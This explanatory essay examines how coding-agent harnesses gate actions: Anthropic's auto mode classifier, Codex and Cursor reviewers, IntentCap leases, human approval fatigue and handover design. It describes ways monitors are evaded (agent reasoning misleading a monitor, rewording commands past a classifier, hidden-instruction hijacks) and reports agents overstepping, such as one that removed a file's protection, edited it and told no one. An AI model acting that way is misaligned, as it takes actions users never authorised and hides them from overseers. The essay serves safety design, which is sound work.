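The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare oversteps are. If one in 1,000 checked actions is an overstep, then over 100,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and let through about ten more oversteps. At that rate, it is worth having unless a miss does as much harm as roughly 800 false alarms. Losing a colleague's unmerged work might do that much harm.

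### What the classifier can see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's own text, because the agent might persuade it to approve something, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also doesn't read the results of tool calls, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner checks those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attempt to hijack it.

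Anthropic tried a classifier that also read the agent's text and the tool results, but it did worse on the set of real oversteps. Another, which read only the tool calls, missed the fewest oversteps but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Leaving out the agent's text also fits the Claude Mythos 5 incident, where the agent's reasoning misled a monitor.

The drawback is that the classifier has little information about the world. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. It also wouldn't receive a listing that showed colleagues' work on five of the old branches. Anthropic has since had the harness collect some facts itself. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, the current version checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. The agent can't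 slant that evidence. A harness could look up branch owners in the same way.

A coding agent can also delegate part of its task to a *subagent*, which receives the assignment where a user's message would normally appear. A classifier that watched only the subagent would mistake any such assignment for a request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts and reviews the subagent's work afterwards.

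### What counts as permission

Auto mode treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so it needs rules for what counts as approval. Anthropic divides the classifier's rules by what can override them. A hard denial, such as the ban on sending private data to outside services, applies whatever the user says. A soft denial covers other dangerous actions, and a listed exception or an explicit request can lift it.

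The request has to describe the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a *force-push*, which overwrites a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. To approve an action the classifier has blocked, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. By that standard, "go ahead" would not be enough, but "you can delete the 26 merged branches on the server" probably would be.

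Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent believes the reason for it has passed. But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, and the harness doesn't store them as rules, so a limit can disappear when the harness compacts a long session, much as Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox did. A user who wants a guaranteed limit has to write a fixed rule.

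Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. An agent that might have asked whether "old branches" included branches on the server is more likely to go ahead, so the classifier has to catch the ambiguity.

### From a single block to manual approval

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. The session then continues. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the harness asks the user to approve actions manually. Users can't change either limit.

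In the March design, the harness ended the run at this point if nobody was there to ask. In Anthropic's current version, the harness refuses the blocked action and lets the unattended agent continue. This keeps a classifier mistake from ending an overnight run, but it also means the harness no longer ends the run when an unattended agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

The limits make sense given how often blocks occur by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent whose actions are all legitimate can expect 0.8 false alarms over 200 checked actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.996^{200}$, or 55%. A harness that handed over control after every block would therefore interrupt about half of such sessions unnecessarily.

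The chance that any three given actions would all trigger independent false alarms is about one in 16 million, so when the classifier blocks three in a row, there is nearly always a common cause. The agent may be repeatedly attempting something it has no permission to do, or the classifier may lack the context to recognize that a certain server belongs to the user's company. Anthropic considers this kind of missing context the usual explanation. The count toward the limit of 20, by contrast, never falls during a session until it reaches the limit, so a harmless agent would get there after about 5,000 checked actions.

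Limiting how many times an agent can be blocked also limits how many times it can retry. If the classifier missed 17% of oversteps and judged each attempt independently, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 98% chance in 20. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises one force-push will probably recognise the next, but rewording a command could still help an agent get it past the classifier.

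Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. This is a light requirement, because one approval doesn't establish why the classifier blocked three actions. But the approval doesn't extend to later actions of the same kind, so the classifier can still block those.

The harness also blocks an action if the classifier gives no usable verdict, for example because its reply is garbled.

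### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

The 17% figure means that about nine of 52 actions got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but treated something in the conversation as consent without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) without mentioning a force-push, or had approved something similar earlier.

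These are failures to judge a mandate, since the classifier had the relevant facts and understood the command. Anthropic tried to fix them by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents a benchmark that isolates this problem by keeping the request, policy and operation the same and changing only the evidence of authorisation, such as who granted a permission or whether they have withdrawn it. A reviewer that judges only how dangerous the operation looks gives the same answer each time and gets half the cases wrong.

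Anthropic's later figures are better. In August 2026 it reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they mostly measure whether the classifier detects danger rather than how it interprets vague consent.

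Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval. But users choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious harm would be more common in manual sessions even if both modes were equally safe.

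Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on ambiguous permissions in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found much worse results. They wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

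This was partly because the exemption for files inside the project let 93 of the 253 actions skip the classifier. When a command the agent expected wasn't available, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had an equivalent effect. The miss rate was 92.9% on clean-up tasks, where the agent did this most often.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It missed 70.3% of the oversteps and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions, so blocking 30% of actions at random would have worked about as well. These requests were ambiguous by design, so the result doesn't contradict the 17% from ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed both the classifier and the model that runs it since April. Still, this test most resembles requests like "clean up old branches", which are common in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) likewise found that agents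 built on different models regularly acted outside the intended limits when instructions for managing software systems left something out.

### Running the command before approving it

Some doubts come from not knowing what a command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever steps the project's makefile lists under `clean`, which might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

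*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. CAPER records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which network connections it attempts. A separate model then compares these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, the harness keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

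The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files, and on 102 safe versions with the same requests and commands. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER, 62.7% with Auto mode, which they ran with a different company's model as the classifier, and 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. CAPER blocked only 1% of the safe versions, whereas the same reviewing model without a record of effects blocked 61.8%. Better evidence therefore reduced both kinds of error, while moving a threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

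A trial run mostly provides better information about what a command would do. It could show that a clean-up command would delete 31 branches, but not whether the user wanted them deleted. If the branches were on a server, it couldn't show the deletions either, because the isolated copy has no network access and would record only an attempt to connect. That record might still be enough for the harness to prompt the user for approval.

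### Automatic review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether an action may cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The second agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. After those denials, the main agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

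The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped. This isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, which came from real cases. The design also depends heavily on where the sandbox boundary lies, because an action inside the sandbox gets no review, even if the user told the agent not to do it.

The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation has access to much more information than Anthropic's, including tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up. It could find out who last changed each branch. But it is also exposed to hostile text and to the agent's arguments, and Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers could mislead it.

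Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit counts only recent denials, so a long, mostly harmless session doesn't gradually approach it, as it would Anthropic's limit of 20. But an agent that oversteps once in every ten reviews would never reach ten denials in 50 reviews, though it would eventually reach Anthropic's limit. After a denial, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer can still refuse it.

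Cursor, another coding tool, uses a small model to decide whether to block an agent's actions. The model can open files before deciding, because a command to run a script doesn't show what the script contains. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. They don't report how many oversteps it lets through, so the low number of interruptions could be due to good judgement or leniency.

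Gomes and McPeak also gave the classifier the same case several times. If it allowed the action six times and blocked it four, they took this as a sign that their policy was unclear and rewrote it. This resembles sampling several readings of an instruction, except that the samples are the classifier's verdicts. A split could equally mean that the user's request was unclear, and then the harness should ask the user.

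### Permissions that can only narrow

These products give the agent broad abilities and look for reasons to withhold some of them. IntentCap, which Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose, starts from what the user specified and never allows more. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post one report to a named project:

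1. Software reads the user's selections and sets the most the agent may do, which is to use those two files and post one report to that project.
2. A language model drafts a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one operation with particular details.
3. An ordinary program checks where each detail came from. Only the user can supply the destination, while the PDFs can supply only the content of the report.
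4. If the details pass, the agent posts the report and the lease expires. Any subtask it delegates gets a narrower lease than its own.

If hidden text in a PDF names a different project, the program finds no matching words from the user and refuses. The language model can be completely wrong without widening the agent's permissions, because it only makes proposals.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they let any detail come from any source, whether the user, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions or the tool results, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. Most of the protection therefore came from tracking which source supplied each detail. But these were replays of recorded events, and the researchers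 have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

When a request is vague, IntentCap requires evidence that an action is authorised, rather than evidence that it is doubtful. The user who wrote "clean up old branches" never named the server, so no lease could include it, and the harness doesn't need to estimate how doubtful the deletion is. IntentCap would also have trouble authorising the local deletions, since the user didn't name those branches either. It thus avoids most misses about scope by giving up much of the implied authority that makes an assistant useful. Users would have to select targets or answer questions more often.

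The opposite approach is to predict what the user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a system on the data-sharing choices of 205 people. It predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% accuracy on high-confidence predictions. Such predictions could help a harness choose which questions to ask the user, but they can't replace the user's answers.

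### Narrowing quickly and widening slowly

Auto mode restores the agent's autonomy after one approval. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, suggests restoring autonomy much more slowly than reducing it. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards. It has no official standing and expires in February 2027.

The proposal gives an agent three levels of autonomy: acting alone, drafting something for a person to confirm, and waiting for a person's authorisation. A single failed check immediately moves the agent one level towards more oversight. It moves back only after its pass rate has stayed above a threshold for a set number of evaluations. If the pass rate falls below a second, lower threshold, further restrictions apply. The gap between the thresholds provides hysteresis, which reduces switching back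 and forth between levels.

The proposal sets no numbers, though they strongly affect how often the agent is restricted. Suppose an agent has two modes and needs 50 passes in a row to return to the wider one. If every action is legitimate but 0.4% of checks fail by mistake, the agent will spend about 18% of its checks in the narrower mode. If 2% fail by mistake, that share rises to about 64%. A slow return therefore requires a very accurate check, or the agent will be restricted much of the time.

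Moving down one step at a time also seems too slow for serious cases. If an agent is searching for other people's access tokens, for example, a drafting mode might still allow the search. Zagarella's rule works best for doubts about skill, where a run of good results is evidence that the agent has improved. It works less well when the scope of the task is in doubt, because fifty correct edits don't show that the user meant to include the server.

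### A switch in the model or in the harness

Developers could instead train the agent's own model to reduce its autonomy when it is unsure. The model has the most information about the task, because it reads the tool results and may be uncertain in ways that no command shows. It can also act earlier. It can ask whether the user meant the branches on the server while it is still listing branches, whereas a harness that checks commands finds nothing to block until the agent tries to delete something.

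The weakness is that the model that makes the mistake also decides whether to stop. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that had the project's policy on protected files in its context and correctly recognised a file as protected, but didn't treat this as a reason to stop. It removed the protection, edited the file and never told the user.

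Giving the model better evidence only partly helps. Wu and colleagues tested CAPER alongside a system that shows the agent what each command changed and leaves it to undo any damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, over four times the share when a separate model saw the effects and decided whether the harness should make them permanent.

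A harness can still stop a mistaken agent, as long as the agent can't change the harness and what triggers the stop doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. The benefit depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned tests that used hidden instructions to try to hijack coding agents. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the attacks' success rate from 19% to 5.8%. For Anthropic's recent models, the rate was 0.09% with no permission checks and zero with auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the harness to prevent. But a model that resists such instructions from outsiders may still read too much into a vague request from its own user.

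Few limits can be written as fixed rules, although a harness built only from such rules would be the most predictable. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in ordinary language. An automated count matched 16.6% of them to a control the product can enforce, and a human check suggested that the true share was lower. For rules about authorisation and approval, the automated figure was 6.9%. A fixed rule can block a command or a file path, but it can't determine whether a change contains a secret or whether someone has approved it.

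The harness therefore needs its own model to interpret most limits, and that model can misread consent just as the agent can. When both misread a request in the same way, only a fixed rule, such as requiring approval for any deletion on a shared server, can stop the action.

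## The person who takes over

Requiring approval for deletions protects a shared server only if the person asked would refuse the bad ones. The threshold formula assumed they always would. Recent tests suggest that people often approve requests they should refuse, particularly after approving many harmless ones.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested human reviewers before it made auto mode the default. In auto mode, a classifier checks a coding agent's actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment and approve or refuse its commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

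Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may not explain all of that drop, since people who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

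Anthropic's figures also show how often the two reviewers caught the same commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught only six, so placing them behind the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

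The study's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose colleagues' work is at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product and doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

In Anthropic's data from ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic believes that many users develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI company Perplexity also regards approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

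Even a user who isn't fatigued may not get enough information from a prompt to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects.

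People do better with short sessions and plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven.

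For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. The participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions. A third group set standing rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that these rules sent back to them.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. A user who never requested the call might still be glad of it. If a principal understands an extra action and agrees to it, the action becomes part of the mandate, and the handover has worked. The approvals in Anthropic's study are much harder to explain this way.

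### What an unreliable review is worth

The threshold formula can include the reviewer's mistakes. Let $e$ be the share of unauthorised actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. Acting without asking still has an expected cost of $(1-p)h$, where $p$ is the probability that the action is authorised and $h$ is the harm if it isn't. Asking now costs $c$ plus the harm from whatever the reviewer lets through, which is $(1-p)eh$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

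$$(1-p)(1-e)h < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{(1-e)h}.$$

With $c = 1$, $h = 50$ and a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 0.98. If the reviewer misses as much as Anthropic's testers did, $e$ is 0.864 and the threshold falls to about 0.85. At the 5% refusal rate seen at the end of long sessions, the threshold falls to 0.6.

An agent that is 90% sure still cannot act safely. Acting at that level has an expected loss of 5, whoever the reviewer is. Asking a perfect reviewer has an expected loss of 1, but asking one of these testers has an expected loss of 1 + 4.32 = 5.32, slightly more than acting without asking. The threshold fell because the review had become nearly worthless, while acting remained as dangerous as before.

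The formula also omits a third option, doing nothing. If the user did want the server branches deleted, leaving them in place might be as bad as two needless questions. At 90% confidence, doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, much less than either acting or asking a careless reviewer. A harness with poor reviewers should therefore block more actions, make more of them reversible, or improve the review.

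The error rate from the study may not apply to doubts about a mandate. The testers had to recognise danger, whereas a user who wrote "clean up old branches" has to notice that a command affects the server and remember whether they meant that. Users know their own intentions better than any tester could, but this only helps if they read the prompt. The formula also leaves out the harm done by wrongly refusing authorised actions.

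Asking too often can increase $e$. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The agent takes 125 actions, many of them chosen to be hard to classify. When the system sent all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%. No people took part, and the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. If real reviewers do tire, $c$ should include the attention that each question takes from later ones.

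An agent can also ask less often by seeking approval for a whole plan instead of each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. In the product's Plan Mode, the user can edit the plan before the agent acts, and Anthropic finds that users tend to want to exercise judgement most on overall strategy.

These rejection rates suggest that people read plans, but they don't measure accuracy, because a plan contains more to disagree with and a user may reject one just to adjust a detail. If a plan includes "delete 31 branches from the shared server", the user can consider that step before the agent starts, when they are already thinking about what they want. But a plan can't cover everything that might happen. If the agent later hits a login error and could try another access token, the user's approval of the plan doesn't settle whether it may.

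### Taking over in the middle

Someone who takes over partway through a task also has to find out what has been happening. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes how ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected.

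Within four seconds, the copilot at the controls had raised the nose enough to trigger a brief stall warning. In less than a minute, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally, and then it stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

The aircraft's systems had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message on the pilots' display clearly said so. The pilots saw a series of messages about its effects, including the loss of automatic thrust control. They noticed that the speeds were wrong but never called for the procedure that dealt with this. The BEA concluded that they probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. The false readings lasted about a minute at most.

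The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Alarms were sounding, and the copilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. To diagnose the problem, he needed to know what had happened and in what order, but there was hardly time to ask. Bringing in a more senior pilot didn't help because nobody could give him a usable account of events.

The BEA also criticised the assumption in the aircraft's safety model that a surprised crew would steady the aircraft, quickly identify the fault and find the right procedure. Neither copilot had received in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude. An agent's user could be similarly unprepared if the agent handles a project for months and then suddenly hands over a half-finished database repair.

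The pilots' doubts were about facts and skill, not authority, so the accident is mainly evidence about how to explain a problem to the person who takes over.

Researchers have measured handovers much more often in partly automated cars. *Takeover time* usually means the time between a request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all using simulators. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They responded faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request came with a sound or vibration.

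*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that the mean times in that analysis averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A substantial minority of drivers also take much longer than the rest, which an average doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which less than 7 seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds probably adequate. Ten seconds is also the normal minimum in UN Regulation No. 157.

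A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their analysis of the 129 studies measured the time takeovers took, not their quality. The copilot of Flight 447 took over quickly by that measure, but the plane crashed. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given more time tend to take over later but perform better, up to a point, while those given too little may overreact. If the request comes too early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

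An agent's harness can usually avoid this trade-off because it can hold a deletion for as long as the user needs. It shouldn't add a countdown just to get a faster answer. If a real deadline exists, such as an expiring access token, the harness should ask early and explain what will happen at the deadline.

### When nobody answers

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave software assistants called Electric Elves to about ten members of their group. Each assistant could delay meetings when its user was late, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what happened when users didn't answer their assistants' questions.

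The first version of the assistant learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, sometimes while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. This led one assistant to wrongly cancel the group's weekly research meeting and another to volunteer its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

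A single time limit was bound to work badly because users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations but an hour on a handheld device. If replies arrive at random at those average rates, a five-minute limit runs out before the user replies 37% of the time at a workstation and 92% of the time on a handheld.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence that sets who may decide, for how long, and how to gain time. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A D marks a step that gains time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. Under HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, asks again, and then decides itself.

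Leaving aside the cost of any D steps, the expected value of a strategy is

$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl[Q(t) - W(t)\bigr]\,dt,$$

where $P(t)$ describes how likely a decision is at time $t$, $Q(t)$ is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is then in control, and $W(t)$ is the cost of having waited that long. For a small meeting in which the user had an active part, the model gave these values:

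| Strategy | User in the office | User away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | About −60 million |
| Ask, then decide | 41.9 | 31.4 |
| Ask, delay the meeting, then decide | 42.05 | 28.0 |

The huge losses come from assuming that the harm from keeping people waiting grows exponentially. More generally, the agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If the harm doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, this never happens, and the agent should leave the decision with the human. Gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time is unnecessary if the user is about to answer and useless if they can't be reached.

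The new version chose its strategy based on the meeting and the user's location, and a penalty effectively stopped it from delaying any meeting more than three times. Users could also set absolute limits, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the researchers report that the earlier catastrophic mistakes never recurred.

Most of this applies to agents with unclear mandates, except for the final A. An assistant that decides whether its user will be late is making a prediction, which may be right. But an agent doesn't gain permission by waiting for an answer, so when permission is in doubt, the sequence has to end with something the principal has already allowed.

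In the case of the branches, the agent could ask on screen, continue the local clean-up, and send one message to the user's phone after an hour. If the user has named a deputy who may decide about the server, the agent could ask the deputy next. Otherwise, it should leave the server alone. Keeping old branches for another week does little harm, and that harm doesn't accelerate, so under Scerri and colleagues' rule the agent can leave the decision with the user indefinitely.

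In other tasks, the agent needs to take a step that gives a person more time to respond. For example, an agent holding a lock on a shared project could save its work and release the lock, if it has permission to do both. Designers should also plan for replies becoming less likely when many agents ask at once, as happened when Waymo's cars overwhelmed their human helpers.

### What a good handover contains

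A bare permission prompt shows the next command and two buttons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, cites earlier evidence that users can answer such a prompt without understanding the request or considering its consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

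An agent should therefore begin a handover by saying what it is unsure about. The pilots of Flight 447 received many messages about the effects of the fault, but none that clearly named it. In the branches example, the agent should say that the request didn't mention the server. If it only asks "Allow this command?", the user has to find the problem, and a tired user probably won't. It also helps to say whether the doubt is about facts, skill or permission, since that determines who can resolve it.

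The user also needs more options than yes and no. With only those two, a user who wants some of the branches deleted has to approve or refuse all the deletions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person can change the details of an action or add context before it runs. The prompts in Yan's study described each action without recommending approval, which seems wise when the agent may have misread the request.

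The handover should explain what the agent has already done and whether anyone can undo it. The captain of Flight 447 lacked this kind of account. Past steps can also change the meaning of a request. Sharing a folder looks harmless unless the user knows the agent has just copied a customer list into it.

Finally, the agent should tell the user what it will do without a reply, such as leaving the server alone. A complete message might read:

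> You asked for old branches to be cleaned up but didn't say whether to include the shared server. The old branches on your machine are gone, but you can restore them for the next 30 days. Nothing has changed on the server, which has 31 old branches. The main version already includes the work in 26 of them, but the other five hold colleagues' work that exists nowhere else. You can leave the server alone, delete the 26, or choose branches from the attached list. If you don't reply, the server will stay as it is.

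## Whether language models step down on their own

The user sees a message like this only if something stops the agent first. A harness that detects a doubtful command can stop the agent, but the model could often stop sooner, so developers train models to pause and ask. In recent tests, models usually applied a clear rule correctly but were much less reliable when they had to notice a limit on their own mid-task.

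### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour Anthropic wants from its model. Anthropic uses the text to produce training examples and to rank the model's responses during training, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* quotes the constitution's preference for "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic also builds ambiguous training scenarios and reinforces the model's choice to pause in them.

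In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit or which other rules might apply, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Anthropic wants its models to distinguish gaps they can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. This is close to the distinction between factual uncertainty and mandate uncertainty. The example involves both, because the limit is a fact, but the agent has to open a drive the user never mentioned to look it up.

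A model trained to pause may do so too often, and Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. The model may also learn to pause only in situations like those in its training. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it revised its safety training after Claude 4 and at first didn't know which changes would carry over to scenarios it hadn't tested.

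OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions when appropriate. If every plausible reading of a request leads to the same action, the agent has no reason to ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An agent following this advice could decide how to sort a repository's branches without asking, but would be much more careful about deleting them.

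In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in guidance on when to ask, because easy cases need little guidance.

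Other researchers train models to ask better questions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) cites Zhao and colleagues, who use rubric-guided reinforcement learning to teach models when to ask and what to ask about. Suri and colleagues separate details the user left unspecified from the model's own uncertainty. Pochampally points out that such work treats a question as a way to get information. A model that has learned to look for missing facts won't necessarily notice when it lacks the authority to act.

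Other influences push models towards acting. Some training rewards only finished tasks. A product's instructions can also work against the model's training, as auto mode's do by discouraging clarifying questions.

### How often Claude Code stops itself

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The data cover 500,000 interactive sessions from before auto mode became the default. On complex tasks, the agent also asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes these results as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty.

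Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of these stops by reason:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the stops, those for vague requests and approvals, clearly concern the mandate. Some of the requests for access probably do too, since an agent that asks for a missing credential avoids the mistake of the agent that searched for other access tokens.

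Anthropic warns against reading too much into the doubling. Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, some of its questions may be unnecessary, and features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The figures count the questions Claude asked, but they don't measure how many were needed or how often it should have asked and didn't.

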